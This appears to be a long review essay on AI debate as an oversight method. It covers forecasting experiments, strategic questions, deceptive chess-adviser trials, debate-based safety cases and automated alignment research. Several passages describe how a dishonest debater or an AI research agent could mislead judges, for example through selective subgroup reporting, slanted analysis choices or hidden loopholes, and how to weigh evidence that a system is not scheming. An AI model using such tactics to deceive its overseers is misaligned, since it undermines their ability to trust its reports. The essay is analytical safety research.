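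Barnes described imitative generalisation in 2021 as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". *Notes on learning the prior*, a later review that examines problems raised by Irving, considers the idea a very instructive exercise but not a complete plan for alignment. The problem it was meant to solve was still unsolved in 2025, when Barnes used translation learned without translated texts as an example of knowledge that no compact argument supports.

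### When somebody has to run the experiment

A debate about an empirical question can end in a claim that no existing evidence settles. Barnes notes that developers can still train a model on such questions if they can run the relevant experiment. In the theory, an experiment can replace a human-judgement query and counts as one query, whether it takes a minute or ten years.

Doubly-efficient debate saves human effort only if the debaters can predict nearly all the answers, but an honest debater may have no reliable way to predict the result of a new experiment. If the debater could, there would be little need to run the experiment. The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues needs 293 runs in their example with a depth of 3. If every run ended in a different six-week trial, carrying out the trials one after another would take almost 34 years. The prover would also have to state every result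 in advance.

AI systems can still help to identify the experiment that would settle a dispute. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, worked with two camps of researchers studying how people perceive groups of faces. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the camps disagreed about whether this overestimate is larger when the group is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

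Language models extracted each side's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined these into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. They varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities. The overestimate was larger when the minority shown was also the minority in the participants' community. The new data, which no argument could have supplied, settled the question, and the camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged once they saw the results. Mellers and colleagues did not compare the process with an ordinary collaboration, so the study does not show how much the AI contributed.

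### Forecasts

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, but often too late to be useful. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a question that will not be settled until 2040. An AI system from the company FutureSearch put the probability at 7%. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads the question. Their agreement is some evidence for the estimates, but all three may have relied on the same information.

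A poll can test a prediction of what people would say, but a future event provides only one outcome to score. Barnes and Christiano found that the obvious scoring rule, which awards the win to whichever debater gave the actual outcome the higher probability, encourages exaggeration. If the right probability is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater beats an honest one 98% of the time.

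They therefore trained debaters to maximise a score that reflects how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater over the other. One such score is the logarithm of the probability a debater assigned to the outcome. With this score, the debater who exaggerates gets about 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the event occurs and 5.3 points less when it doesn't, so the honest debater is ahead by 0.086 points on average.

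Scoring forecasts against outcomes rewards honesty only over many outcomes, particularly when the forecasts are close. If 7% were the right probability, it would take about 1,400 similar questions to gather 20-to-1 evidence for 7% over 8.8%. People will therefore learn almost nothing from the event in 2040 about which AI system's forecast was closer.

Language models are useful forecasters but do not always beat other forecasting methods. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared them with an outside forecast, adjusted for past errors, on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, worse than the outside forecast's 0.076. Combining the two improved on the outside forecast by about 3%.

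Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether discussion improves such forecasts. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Three models each made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then revised their own. The group's forecast was the median of the three. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others of three copies of one model.

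When the different models all had the same background information, discussion reduced their average *log loss* (the negative of the logarithmic score) from 0.501 to 0.481. This is like raising the typical probability they gave to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The p-value was 0.017, but Schneider and Schramm made four such comparisons without correcting for this, and a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The gain was similar, but not statistically significant, when each model had different information. Groups of identical models did not improve and may have become slightly worse.

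That is a concern for AI debate, where the debaters are often copies of the same model. But the models in this experiment cooperated, and they had no assigned opposite sides and no judge to pick a winner. The background information also did not measurably improve the first forecasts, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether discussion helps models share evidence.

In other group experiments, the results depended heavily on who took part and for how long. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared discussion among ten copies of a small Llama model with a market in which they bet on the answers, using two-option questions with known answers. With nine honest copies and one misleading one, discussion reached 74.0% accuracy and the market 67.6%. With one honest copy and nine misleading ones, discussion fell to 44.0%, but the market only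 to 59.6%. In the simulated financial markets of *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), discussion among three agents nearly halved the largest loss compared with one agent, but four agents who talked for five rounds lost money overall.

None of these experiments required a model to defend its forecast step by step, which would be difficult if it could not identify what the forecast depended on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify this. It defines a *crux* as a factual question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. The researchers collected about 30 forecasts for each of 15 Metaculus questions and nine for each of 59 college basketball games, then compared pairs of forecasts to find the cruxes. They also asked models to name the cruxes in advance.

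The lists of predicted and actual cruxes overlapped less than two lists made by splitting the combined cruxes at random would have. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but one of the actual cruxes was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The basketball results are more informative because the model that predicted the cruxes also wrote the forecasts and had read the same scouting reports. For the Metaculus questions, a different model predicted the cruxes without seeing the evidence the forecasters had found online.

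A plan for an argument may leave out the points that matter if it is written before the model has worked through the question. Debate has an advantage because it sets two lines of reasoning against each other, much as Reber and colleagues did to find the cruxes. But one pair may not be enough. In forecasts of basketball games, two forecasts revealed about four distinct cruxes and nine revealed 28, and the total was still rising as forecasts were added.

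## Strategic questions

A forecast asks what will happen. A *strategic question* asks what somebody can achieve when others will respond to each move. "Will our competitor cut its prices?" is a forecast, but "Can we keep our market share by cutting ours?" depends on how the competitor responds, what the company does next, and so on. If *x*₁, *x*₂, … are the company's moves, *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the competitor's replies, and *W* means that the company succeeds, then the claim that it can succeed whatever the competitor does has the form

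∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … *W*(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …).

The claim that a company can succeed against a competitor means that the company has a first move such that, for every reply, it has a further move, and so on until it succeeds. This is hard to check because it has to hold for every reply the competitor could make. If the company knew in advance how the competitor would reply to anything it did, it would only have to find a good sequence of moves.

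### Why one good line of play proves little

A chess player who defends a sacrifice by showing that accepting it leads to checkmate hasn't shown that the sacrifice wins, because the opponent can decline it. A winning strategy has to cover every reply the opponent could make at each turn, not just the one in a single line of play.

In the 40-move game from the discussion of MA, the opponent makes 20 moves with 30 options each, which gives 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, lines of play. A computer listing a billion lines per second would need about 11 trillion years to list them all. If only three replies at each turn were worth considering, there would be about 3.5 billion lines, which a computer could list. But somebody would have to justify ignoring the other 27 replies at every turn, and a dishonest debater could hide the refutation among them.

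Such arguments are also as unstable as possible. At the player's own turns, one winning move is enough, so the sensitivity ρ is 1. At the opponent's turns, the player needs an answer to all 30 replies, so ρ is 30. Over the whole game, these values multiply to 30²⁰. If the strategy fails against only one line of play, the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues may have at most a 1 in 3.5 × 10²⁹ chance of finding that line in each run.

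Sampling can establish a weaker claim, for instance that a strategy beats 99% of randomly chosen lines of play. This is useful when the replies aren't chosen to do harm, as with the weather, but a capable adversary will look for the other 1%.

### How hard these questions are in theory

Even without an adversary, planning becomes hard when the planner sees only part of what is going on. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied a planner that repeatedly chooses an action, after which the situation changes with known probabilities. They compared three cases:

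- If the planner always sees the full situation, it can compute the best plan quickly. With 100 possible situations and 20 steps, a plan is a table of 2,000 actions.
- If the planner sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in NP. A plan is just a list of 20 actions, and this list can serve as a witness.
- If the planner sees only partial signals, the problem is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The best action can depend on every signal so far, and with two possible signals per step there are 1,048,576 histories after 20 steps.

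Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, with partial signals, there is most likely no efficient way to carry out the best plan step by step, even after unlimited computation in advance. Even unlimited training would therefore probably not let a debating model of feasible size play every such game perfectly.

Chess and some versions of Go are harder still if the board can be any size and games can go on indefinitely. They are complete for exponential time, so no program can play them perfectly and quickly on every board. These results describe the worst case, and many positions are easy.

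Some games have a winning strategy that can be stated in one sentence. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can win by taking one match and then always leaving a multiple of four. This rule covers all 243 possible sequences of replies by the second player, and a judge can check it in a minute.

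Requiring a plan to be short makes the general problem easier, but checking the plan can still be difficult. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that, with partial signals, finding the best plan of limited size is complete for NP^PP. Problems in this class have a short witness that can be checked by a procedure able to solve problems in PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Here the plan is the witness, and calculating its exact average performance means adding up an enormous number of possible histories. Estimating the average takes much less computation. If each run either succeeds or fails, about 26,500 simulated runs give the success rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. However, the best short plan may be much worse than the best plan overall.

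The 2018 debate theory fits strategic questions particularly well, because debaters exchange statements in the same way that players exchange moves in a game. Irving and colleagues listed perfect play in any game of limited length, such as Go with a cap on the number of turns, as an example of a problem in PSPACE. But the honest debater has to play perfectly. Requiring it to be efficient as well makes the theory realistic, but debate can then no longer guarantee correct answers to these questions in general.

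### Playing the position out

Irving and colleagues suggested that two AI systems can settle whether the first player wins at Go by playing a game, because the judge then only has to check that the moves follow the rules and count the score. They regarded one game as evidence about the whole tree of possible games if both players are strong enough.

In chess, a much stronger player can win from a losing position. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero has versions that start a game without some of their pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which the engine started without a rook, a handicap that should lose against good play. Its opponents ranged from strong club players to an International Master. The engine won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. A judge who assumed that the winner had started with the better position would have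 been wrong in 18 of the 23 decisive games. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some humans lost with an accuracy of 90–92%.

In 2026 the chess engine Leela Chess Zero offered masters a queen in exchange for a knight, a position most players would resign. It scored over 86% in the first 300 fast games, according to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, and one grandmaster, Jeffery Xiong, eventually came out ahead 20 to 14. The starting position was the same throughout, but the result depended on who was playing and how long they had to think.

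Playing out a position measures which debater plays better. If the side with the winning position plays well enough to keep it, the result also shows which claim is true. That can take a lot of skill. A player who has to find the only winning move at each of 20 turns, and finds it 95% of the time, keeps the win through all 20 turns only 36% of the time. The guarantee for doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, requires the honest side to win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

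Having debaters swap sides can help show whether a win came from the debater's skill or from the position. Irving and colleagues proposed running two debates in which each debater goes first once, to cancel out any advantage from speaking order. If two players play from the same chess position twice, swapping colours, and White wins both games, the position probably favours White, but if the same player wins both, the games mainly show that this player is stronger. Using two copies of one model makes the debaters equally strong, but both copies may overlook the same defence, so even a hundred wins for White would not prove that White has a winning strategy.

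Scoring a debate only as a win or a loss also gives a losing player a reason to take risks. Irving and colleagues noted that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A debater that expects to lose may likewise try something misleading. Leela's wins from a rook down came from complicated positions in which its opponents eventually overlooked something. Irving and colleagues suggested awarding points on a scale, but the judge would then have to rate each side's case, which is harder than picking a winner.

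Some games are too long to play out. For these, Irving and colleagues proposed that a debater could argue that the question cannot be settled within, say, 100 moves. The debaters would then play 100 moves, one trying to win quickly and the other trying to delay. If the game was still undecided, the claim would be accepted. The result again depends on how well the debaters play, since a stronger player might have won in time.

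Sometimes the players' skill is part of the question. If a club player wants to know whether an extra rook is enough to beat the chess engine Leela, games between Leela and other club players are the right evidence, and the perfect strategy is irrelevant. Similarly, a company considering a price war often needs to know what its own managers can achieve against this competitor, so it may learn more from a realistic exercise than from a proof.

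### Choosing between chess advisers

*Deception Chess*, an informal experiment from November 2023, had a player choose moves on the advice of three stronger players whose motives the player didn't know. The player was rated very roughly 800–900 and the advisers about 1500–1600. One adviser wanted the player to win, and two secretly wanted the player to lose. They discussed the moves in a group chat, and the player knew that some of the advice was deceptive. The opponent was a computer program with an estimated rating of 1200–1300. By the standard rating formula, a player 400 points weaker than the opponent would score about 9% without help.

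The player won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. This deceiver had given mostly good advice to build trust, but ran out of time to exploit it because the computer played worse than expected. When the honest adviser recommended a queen move that would have been a serious mistake, the deceiver kept the player from making it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped, which turned out to be correct. Later, the honest adviser proposed a sound sacrifice, but the others found it too suspicious. The player had concentrated on judging moves instead of working out who was lying, and found this much easier than coming up with good moves alone.

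A second game had a larger gap in skill, with a player new to chess and advisers rated about 1900. The player lost after capturing a rook on a deceiver's advice, although the honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder. Time was short, and the player had trouble with chess notation. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead, so they argued from general principles, which made it harder to show why the honest advice was better. The organiser ran only these two games, which are too few to show how often honest advice wins.

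A follow-up, *AI debate*, invited readers to read a debate between two imaginary chess AIs and then choose a move. One strong player replied that the position was not concrete enough to narrow the dispute to a single line. Narrowing a dispute to one point the judge can check works only if the position has such a point.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, ran a larger test in which the advisers were also the judges. Four copies of an AI model discussed four candidate moves and voted on one, with 20 games in each condition. Without a deceiver, the group typically finished about two pawns ahead. With one copy trying to mislead the others, it finished almost three pawns behind. Warning the group that there might be a deceiver recovered most of this loss, but when everyone was honest, the same warning left the group about a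 pawn and a half worse off. Because the copies were equally able, the experiment doesn't show how a weaker judge would do, but it does show that suspicion can lead judges to worse decisions even in debates where nobody is lying.

### A law that somebody will try to exploit

Laws are a harder case than chess, which has fixed rules and a clear result, because people will look for ways to use laws that the drafters never considered. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that Robert Moses needed only a few key phrases to gain enormous power. According to the National Park Service's *Robert Moses Biography*, in 1924 he drafted the legislation that created two New York park bodies, became chairman of both and held the posts for nearly 40 years.

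Clauses that are harmless on their own can cause problems together. Suppose a law sets up a commission to build a bridge. One clause lets it charge tolls, another lets it borrow against future tolls, and a third dissolves it once it has repaid its debts. Each clause is clear and has a sensible purpose. But a chairman who keeps borrowing for new projects can prevent the commission from ever dissolving. A law with 60 clauses has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three to consider, before considering how courts and legislators would respond.

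Brown-Cohen and colleagues used legal drafting to motivate doubly-efficient debate, which suits questions such as what a clause means. The claim that nobody can abuse the law is strategic, because it is true only if every move by an official has an adequate response. An argument for the claim would have to cover all those moves, which is much more work than checking every clause.

An opponent that finds the borrowing scheme can explain it in a paragraph, and the judge can check it against the three clauses. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore suggests having an equally competent "anti-Robert Moses" take part in the drafting. But the opponent has to search for a loophole whose location the drafter already knows. If the opponent finds nothing, the law may be safe, or the drafter may have hidden a loophole too well.

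The debaters could also try to play out this position, with one as the official and the other as the legislature. The judge would have to decide whether each imagined response was realistic. Irving and colleagues describe a related problem with simulations that involve chance: a dishonest debater can choose events that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely result. If a story has 20 developments, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 1% chance of coming true. An honest opponent can respond with an equally plausible story that ends differently, but a dishonest opponent can use the same tactic against a reasonable prediction.

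It may be easier to change the law than to prove it safe. If the law dissolves the commission after ten years, even if it still has debts, and no other clause can extend its life, the borrowing scheme fails. The judge can check this by reading the law, without predicting what a clever chairman would do. The chairman could still persuade a future legislature to renew the commission, but would have to do so openly.

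## Questions of research judgement

Deciding to redesign a law because nobody can prove it safe is a judgement about which approach to take, and researchers often make similar judgements. *Questions of research judgement* are about what is worth doing, whether a method suits its purpose, or whether there is enough evidence. Examples include which of two experiments to run, whether a questionnaire measures loneliness or only shyness, and whether ten studies are enough to approve a drug.

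New observations help with these questions but often don't settle them. Two reviewers may agree that a drug is 93% likely to be safe and still disagree about approving it. The evidence is sufficient only above 95% if wrongly approving the drug would do 19 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, but 90% is enough if it would do nine times as much.

### Defensible choices that add up to a misleading result

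Li and colleagues motivate their protocol with an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The instructions give the question and perhaps some data sources, but leave the agent many decisions, often with several plausible options. They also omit rules that a human researcher would take for granted, such as not calculating hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then building the paper around the most surprising one.

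Suppose the agent studies whether a job-training programme raises wages, and the programme in fact has no effect. The agent tests for an effect in each of 200 subgroups, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so about ten will seem to show one by chance. If the agent reports only that the programme helped rural women under 30, every calculation in its paper can be correct even though the conclusion is false.

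The agent can also mislead less obviously, through choices that an expert could defend individually. For example, it has to decide how to measure wages, which outliers to drop and what to do about missing answers. Suppose there are ten such choices, and each shifts the estimated effect by a fifth of a standard error. If the shifts go in random directions, they typically add up to about 0.6 standard errors. If the agent always picks the option that favours the programme, they add up to two, which is enough to make an estimate of zero look statistically significant.

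With a full trace, an opponent could point to a miscopied figure or a participant whom the agent excluded against its own rule. If the trace covers the whole project, the opponent could also point to the 199 subgroups that the agent left out. But under the rules of doubly-efficient debate, the opponent must show that a step breaks the agreed procedure, so the objection about subgroups works only if the procedure already forbids choosing them afterwards. The ten choices are harder to attack because, even if the agent has to justify each one, the judge will find each justification reasonable.

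A stable decomposition works better here. If each of the ten choices has three reasonable options, there are 59,049 possible analyses. Everyone could agree in advance that support from a majority of them is enough, and the agent could claim that 80% support its conclusion. If at most half really do, at least three eighths of the analyses the agent cites don't support it. Rerunning ten of the cited analyses, chosen at random, would reveal the false claim 99% of the time.

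People still have to decide which options are reasonable. Suppose the result holds under one measure of wages but not under another, so half of the analyses support it. If the agent lists four minor variants of the favourable measure and only one version of the other, the share rises to 80%, and rerunning the analyses confirms that figure. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify the rule for combining subclaims, and they allow the rule to reject correct splits that are hard to verify. This stops a slanted list only if people recognise the slant, and a debater with a sound but unusual list may lose. Neither a trace nor a stable decomposition shows whether the programme was worth studying.

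### What a debate-based safety case assumes

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Developers send a question to a sealed data centre, where the agent works for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper that would have taken people one to two weeks. The agent's reward comes from debate, both before and during deployment.

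The sketch limits the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes value judgements. It still requires research judgement, because a second copy of the system helps developers prioritise and design research directions, which means judging what is worth doing.

The safety case compares debate with a hypothetical process that expands every argument and counterargument and consults simulated human judges about all of them. It assumes that this process would mostly reach the truth and that people's systematic errors are small. Buhl and colleagues say research taste may be an exception, because some truths may be knowable only through experience with many examples. Even if a deductive argument for such a truth exists, it may be too large for training to find. They leave both problems open.

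The sketch could also let through papers that are true but misleading. A checking model debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. The paper about rural women could pass, since nothing in it is untrue. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Debating each action the agent takes would help somewhat, but they think other methods may be necessary for errors that are harmful only in combination. The ten choices about wages are errors of this kind, because each would pass as a reasonable next action.

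### Research that nobody can test in time

These gaps matter a great deal for plans to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can evaluate some work just by checking whether a number improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. In "normal science", they judge hypotheses and experiments with the help of new data or mathematics. In *conceptual research*, they have neither and can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include philosophy and futurism and, within alignment research, overall strategies, safety cases and accounts of how AI systems might become dangerous.

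This definition depends on how people can check the work, not on how much insight it takes. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast for 2040 counts if people have to act on it now.

Carlsmith worries most about automating conceptual research, because experts in conceptual fields disagree so widely and for so long that human evaluation seems unreliable. Splitting up the work or having AI systems debate it may not help enough. In Carlsmith's example, a huge team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if they received it in small pieces and could listen to debates about it.

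Even so, Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. The AI systems would only have to match the best human researchers, and work at that level is easier to supervise than superhuman research. Philosophers often agree on whether an argument is original or an objection is strong, even when they disagree about the conclusion. AI systems could also begin with empirical alignment research, which is easier to evaluate, and use the findings to improve oversight of the other alignment research. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether debate helps people find them.

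Another option is to evaluate the system instead of its output. If a model trained on easy problems also does well on moderately hard ones, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for people to grade.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are less optimistic. They point out that nobody can directly confirm good performance on the hardest problems without a way to grade it. Other sciences can recover from bad judgement. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and physicists later abandoned the idea because of experiments and the theory of relativity. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may deploy it and cause a catastrophe before anyone notices the mistake.

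Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A debate would have the same problem if its judge missed the same kinds of mistakes.

### Good predictions with poor reasons

Experienced researchers often have a sense of which ideas will work, without being able to show why. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested whether a language model can learn this sense. Each question described two ideas from AI research, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least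 one idea published after the model's original training data ended. They counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas.

Trained on the outcomes alone and given summaries of earlier papers, the model was right 77% of the time. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning first, it scored only about 48%, slightly worse than without any training. They had kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, but they suspected that much of it was unsound, because the untrained model was close to guessing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to judge ideas without a written argument, but not that no good argument exists.

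Wen and colleagues also compared the model with 25 specialists on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. The model was right on 29 pairs, and the majority view of five specialists was right on 22. The specialists who turned out to be best on each topic were together right on 27, so the model's lead over them is too small to mean much.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results with a much smaller model. The version trained on outcomes alone was right 77.1% of the time, and a version that gave coherent reasons first was right 71.4% of the time. On the questions from Wen and colleagues, however, a version that reasoned first did best, scoring 67.5% compared with 63.4% for the version trained on outcomes alone.

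That version's reasons had become superficial during training. It sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. Another version stopped giving reasons. When Mule and colleagues penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before making its prediction. Its accuracy was 72.7%.

A judge would be right to reject such reasons, but would often reject a correct prediction along with them. Like the skin specialist who cannot explain a diagnosis, an honest debater with this model's knowledge could predict which idea was more likely to win but could not defend that prediction against an opponent's questions.

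Predicting which idea will score higher on a benchmark is also a much narrower task than deciding what to work on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments for a problem they are given. Models and 24 human experts proposed experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate AI agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results.

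Evidence about choosing directions is less favourable. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers, proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them before another AI system ran them all. In 38% of cases, the experiment a model ranked first was the one AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. Every rating came from an AI model, so the study's conclusions are only as reliable as those models' own research judgement.

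In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with human papers in a blinded review. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Judges who reward a well-presented case may therefore favour ideas that are unlikely to work.

### Work that passes the tests

Automatic checks can confirm that work meets a specification, but the specification may leave out much of what people care about. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared automatic tests with a full review of code that AI agents from early 2025 had written for 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often worked as intended but was not usable as it stood, because of missing tests, formatting problems or poor general quality. METR concluded that automatically scored benchmarks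 may overestimate how well agents perform in practice.

Agents have improved greatly since then, so the study is weak evidence of how good their code is now. But its distinction still matters for checkable arguments. Developers can easily add automatic checks for formatting and test coverage, but it is much harder to write one for whether other programmers will be able to understand the code and build on it.

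Automatic checks can also be a poor guide to what an experiment found. In Kanke's study, the models set a numerical threshold for each experiment in advance, so a computer could check whether the result passed. AI reviewers then judged how the evidence bore on the hypothesis. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold were still informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive.

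The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 in previous years. Proof checkers could in principle confirm all the theorems without helping the committee decide which ones deserve attention. The limit of five makes the most prolific authors do some of the selecting. The videos give reviewers evidence of understanding, though an author could rehearse an explanation.

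### Weighing evidence that an AI system is safe

Before deploying a new AI system, developers have to judge whether they have enough evidence to do so. They cannot safely give the system a chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of its honesty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest that a new system is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. All ten may rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all mislead in the same way.

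Suppose people start out thinking the system is as likely to be scheming as not. A system that isn't scheming would pass every paper's test, and a scheming one would pass each test half the time. If the results are independent, ten passes lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass all ten tests. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, even if every paper reports its result correctly.

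A debate could settle many of the facts behind such an assessment, including how the researchers ran a test and whether the system passed it. Two reviewers could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how likely the shared theory is to be wrong, and so about whether the evidence is adequate.

AI systems may also produce far more research than people can read. An AI agent could pick out a few key papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. In a debate, the opponent could challenge the selection only if the rules let it introduce papers that the first debater left out.

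### Can every judgement be split into smaller ones?

A defender of debate could reply that a safety assessment rests on many smaller judgements, which debaters could keep splitting until each was easy. In one sense this is always possible. The model that Wen and colleagues trained makes each prediction through a finite series of arithmetic operations, which a debater could in principle write out in full. But a judge who checked the arithmetic would learn only that the model had made this prediction, not whether the idea was good.

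Splitting a hard judgement into smaller questions helps only if those questions are easier than the original and there is a valid rule for combining the answers. Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of two projects. It estimates that the first has a 20% chance of producing a result worth 10 points, and the second a 60% chance of producing one worth 3 points. Multiplying chance by value gives 2.0 for the first and 1.8 for the second. But if the first project's chance of success is really 17%, its score falls to 1.7 and the second project is better. Few people can tell a 17% chance from a 20% chance, so the split has replaced one hard judgement with another. The rule may also be wrong, because it ignores what the laboratory would learn if a project failed.

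Bowkis and colleagues give an example from alignment research. To assess whether a new AI system is safe, people may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is. This is still a matter of judgement, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. They think splitting a question is useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but how often this is true in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

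They also argue that existing protocols have no good way to combine uncertain findings whose errors are related. Checking each pair of papers for a shared weakness would not be enough, because a group of papers can be related in ways that no pair reveals. They suggest, among other things, having one AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second system try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People would have less to read and fewer relationships to work out. However, the second system could predict the original conclusions well even if the new studies repeated a mistake that ran through the original research.

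People can sometimes rely on a track record instead, as with the skin specialist. Wen and colleagues' model has a track record for comparing ideas, but no such record exists for judging whether the first AI system of a new kind is safe.

Researchers can at least measure how much splitting helps on questions that specialists can answer and other people cannot. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving such questions to non-specialists, with and without an oversight protocol, and comparing their answers with the specialists' answers. This would show whether debate can bring non-specialists closer to expert judgement, but not whether it can correct a mistake the experts share.
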